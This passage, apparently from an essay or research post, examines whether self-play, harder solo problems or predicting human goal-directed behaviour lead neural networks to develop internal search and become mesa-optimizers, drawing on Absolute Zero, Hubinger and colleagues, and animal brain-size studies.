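A model can also get progressively harder problems without a rival. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model invented programming problems and then solved them. It earned reward for inventing problems that it solved only some of the time, so the difficulty rose with its ability. This training improved its mathematics as well as its programming. *Absolute Zero* calls the method self-play, but the model had no opponent whose moves it had to anticipate. If growing difficulty is what helps, solo problems that keep getting harder could replace an opponent.

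A fair test would match opponents and varied solo tasks on difficulty. One group of agents would play opponents they beat half the time, and the other would get solo problems from the same world that they solve half the time. Researchers could then look for plans in both groups' activations, as they did with Sokoban agents. None of the three self-play experiments made this comparison, so they don't show that opponents produce more planning than varied solo tasks do.

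### Predicting people

Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way a social environment could lead to mesa-optimization. People often act as optimizers, choosing among ways to reach their goals. A network that predicts people well may therefore need some machinery for reasoning about optimization, which it could also use to do its own optimizing. Predicting a decision might even require a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives.

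The suggestion has several steps that can fail separately. If a story says that a woman must reach the station by six and that her bus has been canceled, a network could predict her next move by considering a taxi, a bicycle and a walk, and working out which would get her there in time. It could also have learned that people in stories take taxis when buses fail. Only the first method involves search, and a large model can store a great many associations like the second.

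The chess network described earlier is the closest thing to a test of this step. Its look-ahead may be an imperfect copy of the tree search it learned to predict. If so, a network can acquire some of an optimizer's mechanisms by learning to predict its output.

The next step, reusing social abilities for nonsocial tasks, is doubtful in animals. The lemurs from larger groups were better at a social task but no better at a nonsocial one. DeCasien suggests that reuse in humans may have gone the other way, and that brain regions that first grew for technology later served social life. Reuse is easier in a language model because the model's predictions are also its actions. If it predicts how an engineer would plan a bridge and writes down the prediction, it has written a plan for a bridge. Reuse is also easier in self-play, where an agent whose opponent is a copy of itself can predict the reply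 by working out what it would do in the opponent's place.

Reuse still doesn't give the model an objective. The goal in the story belongs to the woman, and on the next page the model may have to predict the driver who wants to go home. A model that takes a new goal from every text can plan toward many goals without having one of its own. Later training on outcomes rewards the same kind of result across many contexts, so it could attach the reused machinery to a more stable objective. This seems a more plausible route to a mesa-optimizer than prediction alone.

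Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion implies that training on text about people pursuing goals should produce more search than training on equally varied text without them. This is testable, but the second kind of text is hard to find. Almost everything people write reflects somebody's purposes, and text from a simple generator would differ in many other ways.

### Whether either explanation helps to predict training

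Neither the ecological nor the social explanations are specific enough to predict which training runs will produce planning. Both rely mostly on brain size, and both fit only some groups of animals. "Social" is also too broad a category. In González-Forero's model, partners and rivals have different effects, and in birds, holding a territory is associated with a larger brain but having a long-term mate is not.

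A more useful idea from this work is how quickly returns diminish, whatever the source of the problem. Developers can measure something similar. Suppose that on one task, comparing 10 options succeeds 90% of the time and comparing 1,000 succeeds 91% of the time, while on another task the figures are 30% and 60%. Training would favor a more powerful search only weakly on the first task but strongly on the second. Opponents can keep returns from flattening because they adapt, but harder puzzles can too. How much an agent still gains by looking further ahead is therefore a better predictor of planning than whether its training environment contains other agents.
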